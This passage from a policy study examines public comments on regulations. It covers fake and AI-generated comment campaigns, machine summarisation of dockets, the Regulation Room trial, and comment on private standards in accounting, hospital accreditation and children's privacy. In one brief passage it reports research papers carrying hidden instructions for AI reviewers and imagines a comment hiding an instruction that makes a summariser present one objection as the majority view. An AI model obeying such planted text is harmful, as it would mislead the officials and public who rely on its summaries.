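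Many other statutes leave agencies with choices that science cannot settle, and Mendelson thinks the number of comments should matter in those cases. Scientists can estimate how many cancers a limit on arsenic in drinking water would prevent, but they cannot determine how much risk people should accept. Agency officials are not elected and have no special competence to make such judgements. Congress and the president supervise them only loosely, and a vote for a president reveals almost nothing about the voter's views on arsenic. A letter about a specific proposal is better evidence of the sender's views, even if someone else drafted it.

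Mendelson found that agencies often ignore such letters. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission set safety standards for infant bath seats, some commenters argued for a ban, saying that more choice for parents was not worth the risk of babies drowning. The commission did not reply. When the National Park Service proposed allowing jet skis on certain waters, thousands of people objected to any jet skis there, and the final rule did not address their objections. Mendelson does not want agencies to treat comments as binding votes, but thinks agencies should either consider value-based comments seriously or admit that they will not.

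Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2013), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, reply that preferences differ in quality. Some people have studied the options and heard the other side, while others have clicked a button in an email that described one side. An election counts both kinds of preference equally, but a rule gets its legitimacy from reasoned deliberation, so Farina and colleagues think most preferences in mass comments are not good enough, even on questions of value. They add that a government should not actively encourage a kind of participation it does not value.

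In response, Mendelson (2013) argues in *Should Mass Comments Count?* that excluding comments because a group organised them would make the remaining comments much less representative. The Center for Progressive Reform makes a similar point about comments whose wording someone else supplied, since companies also pay professionals to draft theirs. Mendelson thinks a large volume of comments should make officials reconsider and perhaps investigate public opinion more systematically. Even letters based on a misunderstanding are useful, because they show the agency that many people have misunderstood its proposal. Two EPA lawyers, Garbow and McDermott (2014), argue in *Comments on "Rulemaking vs. Democracy"* that agencies should value every kind of participation, since they can encourage better comments without discouraging easy ones.

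Much of this dispute is about how well letters to an agency reflect public opinion, and they probably reflect it very badly. Suppose 60 million people favour a rule and 40 million oppose it. If one supporter in 2,000 writes, the agency gets 30,000 letters in favour. If the opponents are better organised and one in 500 writes, it gets 80,000 letters against. Then 73% of the letters would oppose a rule that 60% of people support. A random survey of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure. This objection doesn't defeat Mendelson's proposal, because she would use the letters as a reason to investigate, but using them as a tally is much harder to defend.

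### Fake comments

People can easily manipulate comment counts. In 2017, the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents per comment, according to WNKY's *NY AG*. The work was done by "lead generators", marketing firms that collect people's details. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that the Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers knew directly of the fraud. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in total, according to Law Street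 Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

On the other side, one college student in California apparently also submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The fake comments probably did little to change the FCC's decision. In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel of Stanford University examined about 800,000 comments with original wording and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal, but the FCC repealed the rules anyway. The fake comments did more damage to the docket. Reading 22 million comments at one minute each would take one person about 180 years of full-time work. The industry campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress, where apparent public support may have more influence than it does at an agency.

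### Comments written by machines

Most of the net neutrality fakes predated modern language models and relied on copied or formulaic text, which software can detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, showed that this defence would not last. Weiss used GPT-2, an early language model far weaker than those available to anyone today, to write differently worded comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal website accepted 1,001 of them, more than half of all the comments on the plan, before Weiss stopped and withdrew them. Weiss's paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, reports that people who tried to tell these comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

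A comment is fake if the named sender does not exist or never agreed to send it. A machine-written comment can be genuine, since a person may ask a chatbot to express a view they hold and then send the result. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had helped to write about 18% of the text in recent consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Most of the people who used them presumably had real complaints. An agency that rejected every comment with signs of machine writing would therefore exclude real people, including some who find formal writing difficult.

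#### The South Coast case

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted on a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. The district had received more than 20,000 opposing comments, which a spokesperson called "an unusually high number". The board rejected the proposal seven to five, according to Canary Media's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*.

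The *Los Angeles Times* later obtained public records showing that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Government Technology, which republished the story, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media describes him as having ties to industry.

The records establish where the emails came from, but it matters more whether the people named in them had agreed to send them. Environmental and health advocates have asked state and local officials to investigate. Planning Magazine wrote only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. If the software used names without permission, the campaign was fraud, but if it only helped willing residents phrase their objections, the campaign differs little from the form letters that environmental groups have sent for decades.

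The effect on the vote is also uncertain. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* reports the newspaper's conclusion that the flood of comments "almost certainly" influenced the board. Members may have had other reasons for voting no, but two changed votes would have reversed the result. Such influence is more plausible here than it would be at the EPA, because most board members are local elected officials, who have reason to worry about 20,000 angry residents.

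Similarly, Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* alleges that opponents of appliance standards in the San Francisco Bay Area used fake AI-generated letters. Earthjustice is campaigning for those standards, and the same web page asks readers to send a letter, so the allegation needs independent confirmation.

#### When every letter is different

Campaigns used to be easy to recognise because the letters were nearly identical. The EPA could post one example with a count of the rest and answer them all together. A language model can give every letter its own wording, anecdote and tone, so agencies, and researchers who detect campaigns by matching ten-word phrases, could mistake one campaign for thousands of independent comments.

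Machine writing may also blur the distinction between the number of comments and the strength of their arguments. A form letter usually contains little that an agency must answer, but a language model can produce a thousand different technical objections, some of them sound. A court would ask whether the agency had answered the significant ones, regardless of what wrote them. This could help a tenants' association that cannot afford an engineer, but it could also let a company overwhelm an agency with plausible objections for much less than the cost of the 3,000 pages of test results in the earlier example of information capture.

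### Machine summaries

Agencies already use software to handle large volumes of comments. Some agencies remove duplicates and publish only a representative copy, as *Public Pressure* notes. Language models can also group comments that make the same point in different words.

The British government built a tool called Consult to analyse consultation responses. It tested the tool in 2025 on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which had drawn over 2,000 responses. Consult proposed themes and sorted the responses into them, and officials checked its work. The government reported that the results were very close to those of officials who sorted the responses themselves, and that the differences had little effect on how the themes ranked. This is encouraging, but agreement on the common themes does not show that the tool would detect a rare one.

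Important comments are often rare. Suppose 5,000 people comment on a draft test for AI models. Most say that it is too strict or too lenient, but one points out that every test question is in English, although the models answer in 40 languages. A summary that lists only the themes raised by at least 1% of commenters would omit this point, even though it is significant enough that an agency would have to answer it.

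Summaries can also lose the views of whole groups. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2024), Yusen Zhang and colleagues tested whether summaries of reviews, social media posts and other texts reflected the mix of people or opinions in the originals. Summaries by both language models and humans often did not, so having officials write the summaries instead would not guarantee fairness. For example, if people with limited English write shorter and less orderly comments, a tired official could overlook them as easily as a machine could.

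A commenter can also try to manipulate the software. In 2025, *Nikkei* found research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Someone could hide a similar instruction in a public comment to describe the writer's objection as the majority view.

### What a small verifier could do

A verifier might have only three people to handle comments. If 20,000 arrived and each took three minutes to read, the work would take 1,000 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work for all three. No law would require the verifier to read every comment, and it would most likely skim a machine summary or stop inviting comments.

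A random sample of 400 comments would show, to within about five percentage points, what share opposed the draft, but it would have only a 2% chance of including the one comment about languages. The staff would do better to have software group similar comments, then check a few from each group and read every comment the software could not place. A language model could also compare each comment with the draft and flag any that identified a specific fault, however few people had raised it.

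The verifier could check authenticity by emailing a random sample of commenters to ask whether they had sent the comments in their names. Many would not reply, but even a few denials would be a reason to look at the whole batch. Mendelson proposes limiting identical submissions from one person and disclosing which groups sponsor commenting websites. Both measures would also help, though software that rewords every letter could evade the limit.

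Some questions are about values, such as how many harmful answers in a thousand a test should allow. A verifier trying to learn what the public thinks about such a question would learn more from a small survey than from counting comments. It should be especially wary of comment counts on AI standards, because a large AI developer could use its own chatbot to ask hundreds of millions of users for comments, and the chatbot could write those comments.

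The choice of summarising software also raises a conflict of interest, because the most capable language models come from the companies that verifiers would assess. A verifier might use a developer's model to summarise complaints that the verifier's own tests of that model were too easy. The verifier could reduce this risk by also running the comments through a competitor's model and having a person read the comments on which the two summaries differed.

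## Trials and surveys of lay people commenting on technical drafts

Lay people can tell a regulator things it does not know, mostly about how a rule would work in their own lives. In the best-documented trial, Cornell University's Regulation Room, two federal agencies said that such comments had influenced their rules. But only about 1% of the site's visitors commented, even though it offered researchers' plain-language summaries of the drafts and help from trained moderators.

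### An example: 20 test runs

Suppose a draft verifier standard contains the sentence "A model passes if it shows no failure in 20 test runs." In each run, a tester asks the model for something harmful, and the model fails if it complies.

If a model fails each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, it passes a test of *n* runs with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails 5% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through 20 runs without a failure, and about a 0.6% chance of getting through 100.

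| How often the model fails | Chance of passing 20 runs | Chance of passing 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of runs | 82% | 37% |
| 5% of runs | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% of runs | 12% | 0.003% |

The number of runs therefore determines how often an unsafe model passes and how often a safer one fails. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 2% chance of failing the short test and almost a 10% chance of failing the long one. Longer tests also cost more. How to balance these errors and costs is a public question, though few lay readers would see it in the draft.

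An engineer who read the draft might point out that if all 20 runs use nearly the same wording, they are not independent, and a model that passes the first will probably pass the rest. The draft also sets no limit on retakes. A model that fails 5% of runs has a 74% chance of passing the 20-run test at least once in three attempts.

Other people could contribute first-hand knowledge or a value judgment. A volunteer on a crisis line might know that some callers spend whole nights with a chatbot, asking for the same thing in dozens of ways. If a model fails 5% of the time, such a caller would have a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts. A parent might say that a test which passes a third of such models is too weak, whatever a longer one would cost. The engineer's correction takes training, but the volunteer and the parent only need to understand how the number 20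 affects the test's result.

### What individuals usually write

Few individuals make technical points of their own. Holm and Goodwin searched for technical terms in 88,925 comments on five federal energy and climate rules, on subjects from clothes washers to power lines. Their earlier study of the same rules, *Bridging the Participation Gap*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, found that 98% of comments came from individuals. Most of these were copies of fewer than ten templates, overwhelmingly about climate change. Organisations covered a much wider range of technical topics.

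The few personal accounts came from individuals. One retired cyclist told the Department of Transportation that they had commuted by bicycle for more than 40 years in five metropolitan areas, and that drivers' behaviour since the pandemic had made cycling harder. The rest of the comment came from a form letter. Holm and Goodwin argue that form letters push people to use superficial technical language instead of describing what they know from experience. They partly blame the courts, which hold agencies to account for ignoring technical and legal arguments but generally not for ignoring stories.

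This is plausible, but Holm and Goodwin designed their word lists to detect technical topics, so the lists are only a rough measure of how common personal accounts are. The cyclist also might not have commented at all without the form letter.

A much larger collection of comments gives a somewhat better picture of individuals' expertise. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies since 2016. It grouped near-identical letters so that campaigns would not dominate the results, and used language models to classify what remained. Nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical, for example because it addressed a specific provision or cited a statute. But scientific and technical evidence was the main concern in only 0.2% of what individuals wrote, compared with about 15% for industry. Individuals wrote most often about the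 environment (35%), public health (20%) and fairness (12%).

In a sample of 558 rulemakings, commenters addressed an average of 46% of the proposed provisions. Half of the provisions that received any comments received no more than two. In a technical standard, a sentence about the number of test runs could easily receive none.

Commenting online does not seem to make people more thoughtful than commenting on paper. *Democracy and E-Rulemaking* (Schlosberg, Zavestoski and Shulman, 2007) reports a telephone survey of 1,556 people who had commented on rules about wetlands, mercury pollution or fuel economy. The survey was meant to measure deliberation, such as whether people had gathered information, engaged with other positions or changed their minds. It found modest signs of deliberation and no significant difference between online and paper commenters, but clear differences between people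 who had written their own comments and people who had sent form letters.

The survey relied on respondents' accounts of their own behaviour. The researchers chose controversial rules with open online dockets because they expected more deliberation there, so commenters on an ordinary rule might deliberate less. Surveying only commenters also leaves out people who opened the draft and gave up.

### How hard the drafts are to read

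In 2010 the Department of Transportation proposed new rights for airline passengers in a notice of almost 26,000 words, plus another 35,000 words of economic analysis. Farina, Newhart and Blake (2015), in *The Problem with Words*, compared this with an imaginary 207-word notice they put together from news reports. A major airline and a frequent traveller could both understand the short notice. The airline's experts could use the long one to write a detailed comment, but the traveller would probably learn no more from it than from the short one.

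The department could not have published only the short notice, because a court would almost certainly have rejected the rule for giving people too little information to comment on. The detail that lets experts check an agency's reasoning also keeps other people from taking part.

Executive summaries were supposed to help with this. In 2012 the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to put "straightforward" summaries in long or complex rules. Farina and colleagues examined summaries from 2010 to 2014, using several formulas that estimate the American school grade a reader needs. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

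grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

About 80% of American adults read below the tenth-grade level. The summaries averaged grade 15 (college level), only about half a grade easier than before the instruction. On average, they were harder to read than the rest of the explanatory text they were meant to simplify. Agencies that had written summaries before did slightly worse than those that hadn't. The EPA's chemicals office wrote noticeably clearer summaries than the agency's other offices, so drafting habits may matter, but that office had written only eight.

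Potter argues that agencies write less readably when they expect opposition, which suggests they may not always want to be clear. But a review on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog calls Potter's evidence ambiguous, because an agency might also write at length to build a record for court.

A more basic limitation of readability formulas is that they measure only the length of words and sentences. The sentence about 20 test runs scores below grade 5, so a ten-year-old could read it, but even a well-educated adult could miss what it implies. The draft would need another sentence to make this clear, such as "A model that gives a harmful answer once in 20 tries will pass this test about one time in three."

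### Regulation Room

Regulation Room aimed to find out how much better lay people would comment if they had help. Cynthia Farina's group at Cornell, which also argued against giving weight to most mass comments, ran the website alongside the official comment periods for real rules. As a private university, Cornell could experiment more freely than the Department of Transportation, where officials had considered a blog about rulemaking but met legal and organisational obstacles (Farina, Newhart and colleagues, *Rulemaking 2.0*, 2011).

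The main account is *Regulation Room* (Farina, Epstein and colleagues, 2013), which covers five rules, four from the Department of Transportation and one from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The team chose rules that would directly affect people who seldom comment, such as truck drivers, travellers with disabilities and people with troubled mortgages.

#### Plain summaries and moderators

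Several weeks before each comment period, the team began looking for the people the rule would affect. They contacted membership associations, trade publications and bloggers. Over the five rules, they also sent 1,218 tweets and wrote 469 Facebook posts. Newspaper coverage was surprisingly good at bringing people to the site.

The team split each proposal into six to ten topics, based on what commenters would need to know, and departed from the agency's order where necessary. They rewrote the material in plain language and linked it to the original text. Visitors had to attach each comment to a particular passage, which discouraged general remarks about the whole rule. At first many people attached all their comments to the opening passage, so the team added an index. They left out voting because they did not want visitors to think that the agency would decide by counting votes.

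Law students trained in group facilitation replied to comments as moderators. One discussion concerned a plan to make trucking companies install electronic recorders that log driving hours. A commenter complained that the industry was already struggling and that the businesses shipping and receiving goods should be more accountable. The moderator noted that another user had made a similar point, then asked how a rule could give those businesses a bigger stake in compliance and whether the agency could lower the costs some other way. Answers to those questions would be more useful to the agency than the complaint alone.

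Sixteen students moderated the discussion, according to Route Fifty's *Will e-rulemaking catch on?* (2011). Near the end of each comment period, the researchers posted a draft summary for users to comment on, then filed the final version with the department as an official comment.

#### Who took part

| Rule | Days open | Visitors | Commenters | Comments | Moderator replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
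| Texting by truck and bus drivers | 34 | 1,999 | 18 | 32 | 16 |
| Airline passenger rights | 110 | 19,320 | 348 | 931 | 203 |
| Electronic recorders in trucks | 106 | 8,885 | 68 | 235 | 111 |
| Accessible airport kiosks and travel websites | 112 | 12,631 | 31 | 103 | 60 |
| Home mortgages | 60 | 12,665 | 144 | 236 | 109 |

Across the five rules, 609 of 55,500 visitors (1.1%) commented. The rate ranged from 0.2% for the airport kiosk rule to 1.8% for the passenger rights rule. The texting rule drew 18 commenters, although the government expected it to affect 357,000 small businesses and other small organisations.

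A low rate is not necessarily a failure, since one good comment can change a rule and many visitors may only have wanted to read. But the help was labour-intensive, because the students rewrote each proposal and wrote about one reply for every three comments.

The site attracted newcomers. Depending on the rule, between 64% and 98% of registered users had never taken part in a federal rulemaking or did not know whether they had. In voluntary surveys afterwards, 71% of respondents said they better understood what the agency was trying to do, and 77% said they better understood other people's arguments. But only about 160 people answered each question, and they were probably among the keenest users. The surveys also relied on self-reports and did not test what people had learned.

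#### What the agencies used

By the time of the 2013 account, two of the five rules were final, and both agencies had cited comments from the site. The Department of Transportation mentioned them when discussing almost 20 sections of the passenger-rights rule. The department said the comments had influenced its decision to require clearer information in fare advertising, which airlines had opposed.

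The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had proposed letting borrowers report errors to their mortgage company orally as well as in writing. Some commenters on the site worried that a borrower might believe the company had fixed an error when it had no written record of the report. The bureau dropped the proposal and kept requiring written reports.

By the agencies' own account, lay comments passed the effect test, but there are reasons for caution. The Department of Transportation had made Regulation Room its flagship open-government project and so had an interest in giving it credit. Mortgage companies may also have had their own reasons to prefer written requests. The researchers were evaluating their own website. They also had no comparable group of rules without such a site, so they could not tell what the agencies would have done anyway. Officials told them that the comments contained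 information the agencies would probably not have received otherwise, but were reluctant to discuss details in case someone used them in a lawsuit.

The kiosk rule offers a possible example of that information. The department proposed making airport check-in kiosks accessible to travellers with disabilities, and national disability organisations strongly supported this. Several travellers with disabilities were less sure. They had seen other services become automated, such as banking with cash machines, and feared that airlines would employ fewer of the staff who helped them through the airport.

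Farina and colleagues call this "situated knowledge", what people know from living with the problem a rule addresses. The travellers questioned whether kiosks were the right remedy, but did not correct the engineering. They also raised a concern not emphasised by the organisations representing them. Garbow and McDermott, the EPA lawyers, also value informed comments from people with "situational knowledge".

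In most of the documented successes, lay commenters such as the airline passengers and mortgage borrowers described how people behave and what could go wrong for them. No lay commenter in these examples found a mistake in a calculation.

### Help from AI

A language model could now do some of the moderators' work at very little cost, by explaining a draft or helping someone write a comment. Spangher and colleagues note that researchers and policymakers still lack systematic evaluations of this kind of help. They instead tested what models write on their own when asked how a proposed rule should change.

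The researchers gave several models, including GPT-5, the proposals from the 558 rulemakings and compared the models' points with those in real comments. Only about 18–30% of the models' points matched one that a person had made. The differences were largest where lay people have most to offer. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, wrote mostly about procedure. Value-based arguments made up 4.5% of its points, compared with 27% of people's, and arguments from experience made up 0.8%, compared with 5.8%.

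For most models, comments that addressed the same point as a real commenter agreed most often with government bodies and least often with labour unions. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of stakeholder did not correct this imbalance.

Newer models might do better than the ones in the study, which are no longer the strongest available. But even a very capable model has no first-hand experience of needing help at an airport. The results are a good reason not to let a chatbot decide what a comment should argue, but they are less relevant to someone who tells it their own story and asks for help with the wording.

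In the same experiment, the models addressed 78–99% of the provisions in a draft, far more than people did, so a more promising use may be to direct readers to provisions that would otherwise get no attention. A reader of the draft AI standard could ask a chatbot which numbers determine how often an unsafe model passes. The chatbot could find the sentence about 20 runs and calculate the 36%, leaving the reader to decide whether that was acceptable.

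Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning people to receive only the draft, the draft and a plain summary, or the draft and a chatbot, then comparing how many in each group noticed the problem with 20 runs. They should also check the chatbot's explanations for errors and bias, because the chatbot could give the same misleading explanation to every reader who used it.

### Applying the results to frontier AI

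The rules discussed on Regulation Room involved relatively little science or engineering, and travellers had sat through delays and truck drivers had kept logs. Members of the public may have similar experience of companion chatbots, for example from watching a teenager use one. But hardly anyone has first-hand experience of a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so lay comments on standards for catastrophic risks would consist mainly of value judgments.

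The trial is a poor guide to how well people would make those judgments, because the moderators encouraged reasons and personal accounts, and none of the five rules involved weighing a small chance of a disaster against the benefits of a new technology. The studies of ordinary comments cover only what people chose to write, so they don't show what people could have written if someone had explained the choice to them.

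A verifier that wanted to copy Regulation Room would also have to decide who should write the plain summary. Cornell's researchers had no stake in the airline rule, but a verifier summarising its own draft might describe the 20 runs as "repeated testing", and few readers would think to object. An outside group would have less reason to be vague, but would need access to the full draft and someone who could work out the implications of its numbers.

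The verifier might also find it harder to persuade people to comment. In the Cornell team's experience, outreach worked best when it explained how the rule would affect people personally and stressed that the agency was legally required to consider every comment. A verifier could not truthfully claim such a requirement for a draft of its own tests under either the FRONTIER Act or California's SB 813.

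## Comment on privately written standards in other fields

Several private bodies already put their standards out for public comment, either by choice or because a government agency must consult the public before approving them. Comments have changed many of these standards, especially where commenters could point to a public rule that the standard had to match. But few people comment, and most who do have a professional interest in the subject.

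### Accounting standards

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body founded in 1973, writes the rules that American companies use to prepare their accounts. The SEC recognises these rules, so listed companies have to follow them. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), also private, writes standards that more than 100 countries use in some form.

Each board publishes its drafts free, invites letters from anyone and posts the letters online. The staff summarise the letters, the board discusses them in public, and it publishes the reasons for its main decisions with the final standard. The boards' own procedures require all this. But a commenter who thinks a board ignored a good argument cannot ask a court to set the standard aside, the way a critic of a federal rule can.

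#### Who writes to the boards

Companies that produce accounts, which accountants call "preparers", sent the IASB more letters than any other group from 2002 to 2006, followed by the accounting profession and national standard setters. Preparers also tended to write later in the process than the other groups. Companies dealing with the EPA were most active before the draft appeared, but the two findings may not conflict, because letters do not record private conversations.

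One IASB consultation drew 193 letters, according to Banking Day's *Gathering stakeholder feedback on accounting standards*. National standard setters sent 31, groups representing preparers sent 24, and individual preparers sent 23. Another 24 came from students who wrote them as coursework, and the IASB's staff left these out of their analysis. An American agency could not safely do the same, because it must consider a significant point no matter who makes it.

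Language and money also affect who takes part. In a doctoral thesis on the body that advises the European Union about IASB standards, Weiss found that preparers and accountants dominated that body's official process. Most Europeans who commented wrote only to the IASB, and their English, available time and the size of their organisation helped explain this choice.

The standards are mainly meant to help investors, but the boards have found investors harder to recruit. In *Meet Our Financial Statement Users*, the FASB quotes an investment researcher who said the board was always looking for investors' views to balance the "strong opinions of preparers and auditors". In a letter urging the SEC to reform the FASB, AOCI (2020) argued that the board and the foundation that oversees it both had too few investors as members. Investors do sometimes comment in large numbers. When the IASB's sister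 board for sustainability reporting published its first two drafts in 2022, users of company reports and preparers were the two largest groups of commenters.

#### Whose views prevail

A few well-informed letters can change an accounting standard. The accounting adviser Scott Taub told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, about a company that was reluctant to comment on a joint project of the two boards. Taub urged the company to explain its practical experience of the problem. The company and some others in its industry eventually did, and the final standard took the approach the company wanted. Taub doubted that the FASB would have made the change otherwise. This is one adviser's account, but it fits the evidence from federal agencies that specific information helps a comment succeed.

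Objections about cost can also narrow a standard. In 2023 the IASB proposed that companies disclose loan terms under which an event specific to the borrower could change the payments. For example, the interest rate might fall if the borrower cut its emissions. Many commenters objected that the disclosures would cost preparers more than they were worth to investors, according to the IASB's *Summary of feedback from comment letters*. The final version, issued in 2024, exempted terms that relate directly to ordinary lending risks, such as the risk that the borrower will not repay.

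The number of letters is a poor guide to the result. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. It received more than 1,700 letters, mostly opposed. The Senate then condemned the plan by 88 votes to 9, and the FASB settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost in a note. The board tried again after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It received over 14,000 letters, many of them form letters against the proposal, and the House of Representatives voted to block most of it. The Senate did not do the same, and the FASB adopted the rule in 2004. Support in Congress seems to have mattered more than the number of letters.

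The wider research on the IASB, about 75 studies published from 2002 to 2023, broadly fits the theory that groups take part to protect their own interests and that the board's practices reflect this. But the theory is hard to disprove, because a company may act entirely from self-interest and still give the board a good argument.

### Hospital accreditation

To be paid by Medicare, American hospitals must meet federal conditions on matters such as fire safety and surgical care. State inspectors can check compliance, or a hospital can hire a private accreditor to inspect it against the accreditor's own standards. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, treats hospitals as having met the federal conditions if they pass an inspection under an accreditation programme it has approved. This resembles the verifier model, because the hospital chooses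 a private inspector and the government approves the inspector's standards.

By law, CMS must ask for comments before approving an accreditor. Within 60 days of receiving a complete application, it publishes a notice and allows at least 30 days for comment. It must decide within 210 days. An approved accreditor has to reapply at least every six years. In April 2026, CMS (2026) invited comments on an application from the accreditor DNV. The notice must name the accreditor and describe its request but doesn't have to reproduce its standards, so a patient who wanted to comment on a particular standard might have to find the text elsewhere.

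#### Two approvals

When the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality first applied to accredit hospitals, CMS (2013) received 56 comments, all in support, and so had no objections to answer. The commenters said that the applicant's standards closely matched the federal conditions. Such agreement suggests that many commenters already knew the organisation and perhaps wrote at its request.

The approval of the Joint Commission, a long-established accreditor, drew fewer comments but more criticism. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025) describes the views of at most 11 commenters. Judging by their content, most comments came from people who run, equip or maintain hospitals.

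At least four of the comments complained that the Joint Commission required more than the federal fire-safety codes. One objected to a rule that fire drills must be at least an hour apart. Another objected to requirements for latches and fire ratings on certain doors, because hospitals had to pay to fix "deficient" items that the codes allowed. CMS gave all four almost the same answer, saying that it had checked that the standards met or exceeded the federal conditions and that an accreditor was free to exceed them.

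Other comments concerned conflicts of interest. One commenter pointed out that a for-profit arm of the Joint Commission sold training materials and interpretations of the standards by subscription. CMS replied that it reviewed the Joint Commission's policies for avoiding conflicts, but did not discuss whether the sales were a problem.

The Joint Commission made six sets of changes to its inspection process before CMS approved it. For example, inspectors now have to visit every inpatient location rather than a sample. CMS attributed all six to its own review, which included watching an inspection, not to the comments. One commenter had complained that fire-safety inspectors lacked basic knowledge of the codes, and one of the changes gave these inspectors more guidance and training. The comment may have helped, but CMS could easily have found the problem without it.

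In this case, CMS's own review achieved more than the comment period did. CMS had the staff to examine the accreditor's work and the power to withhold approval. A better-informed public might have contributed more, but an objection that a standard was unwise would still have failed if the standard met the federal minimum.

CMS also writes general rules for accreditors. In June 2026 it issued one on its oversight of them and took comments until 17 August, according to ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026). ACHC, itself an accreditor, told readers of its summary where to find the commenting instructions, but patients had no equally obvious source of such a reminder.

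### Children's online privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 generally requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act through a public rule. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the FTC to approve them as a "safe harbor". If the FTC approves them, it treats a company that follows them as complying with the rule.

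The FTC must take public comment on the guidelines and decide within 180 days. It asks whether the guidelines protect children at least as well as the public rule, whether the group has an effective way to check its members, and whether members have enough reason to comply. In the rounds with known dates, people had about a month to seven weeks to comment.

The table covers ten applications and is based on the FTC's decision letters and announcements. CARU is an advertising industry body, ESRB rates video games, and TRUSTe certifies companies' privacy practices.

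| Year of decision | Applicant | Comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | CARU | Not stated | CARU amended its application |
| 2001 | ESRB | Not stated | ESRB amended its application |
| 2001 | TRUSTe | 2 | TRUSTe clarified its requirements |
| 2004 | Privo | 7 | Approval, with no change linked to comments |
| 2010 | i-SAFE | 14 | Rejection |
| 2012 | Aristotle | 6 | Aristotle revised its application |
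| 2014 | kidSAFE | 11 | kidSAFE changed its seal and complaint procedure |
| 2014 | iKeepSafe | 4 | iKeepSafe made optional wording mandatory |
| 2017 | TRUSTe (changes) | 6 | Approval, with no change linked to comments |
| 2018 | ESRB (changes) | 5 | ESRB made at least ten changes |

The eight rounds with known totals drew 55 comments in total, or about seven each. The FTC's 2019 review of its own public rule drew over 175,000, according to the agency's *COPPA Final Rule* (2025).

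#### What the comments achieved

Whenever the FTC reported objections to an application, the applicant changed its text or the FTC rejected the application. In 2001 the FTC announced that CARU had amended its application to address the comments, and it later reported that ESRB had done the same. Two commenters complained that TRUSTe did not clearly state when websites had to notify parents. The revised version did, according to the FTC's *Application of TRUSTe, Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule Safe Harbor Program* (2001).

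Some later changes were also to wording, but they affected what companies had to do. The FTC's *Application of iKeepSafe Safe Harbor Program* (2014) records that commenters noticed "permissive" language in iKeepSafe's draft and that the applicant replaced it with mandatory language. According to the FTC's *Application of kidSAFE Seal Program* (2014), commenters worried that parents would confuse kidSAFE's various seals, and the applicant changed the seal to address these and other concerns, including some from the FTC's staff. The staff's involvement makes it hard to know how much credit commenters deserve.

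The rejection of i-SAFE raises the same difficulty. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, compared the application with the public rule line by line and found that i-SAFE required a link to a website's privacy policy only where the site collected "online contact information", such as an email address. A site would not have needed the link where it asked only for a child's telephone number, although the public rule required one. The group also objected that i-SAFE could inspect websites as rarely as every other year, although every approved programme did so at least once a year.

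In *Application for Approval of i-SAFE's Proposed Safe Harbor Program* (2010), the FTC rejected the application partly because of infrequent inspections and weak requirements for privacy links. It did not credit the Center for Digital Democracy with either point, and FTC staff may have found both themselves. The FTC did credit "several commenters" with noticing that i-SAFE's own website broke the public rule. The FTC went further than the Center, which had recommended approval if i-SAFE fixed the faults.

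The clearest evidence of influence comes from the FTC's *Application of the Entertainment Software Rating Board for Approval of Modifications* (2018). When ESRB proposed changes to its guidelines, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood asked for eight amendments, and ESRB made them all. One changed "should" to "must" in a sentence telling companies not to collect information they were not using. Another kept a child's street-level location on the list of personal information after ESRB had proposed removing it.

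A third group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), commented in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018). The FTC agreed that the guidelines should also protect children living outside the United States, and that companies could not avoid asking for consent by making data anonymous after collecting it. But it let ESRB stop requiring pop-up messages that tell children they are leaving a website. The FTC considered the messages good practice, but the public rule did not require them.

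The private guidelines only had to match the public rule, so commenters who found a gap between the two had a strong argument, but those who wanted more protection than the rule offered had almost none. The hospital comments failed for a similar reason, although most of those commenters wanted weaker standards.

#### Who commented

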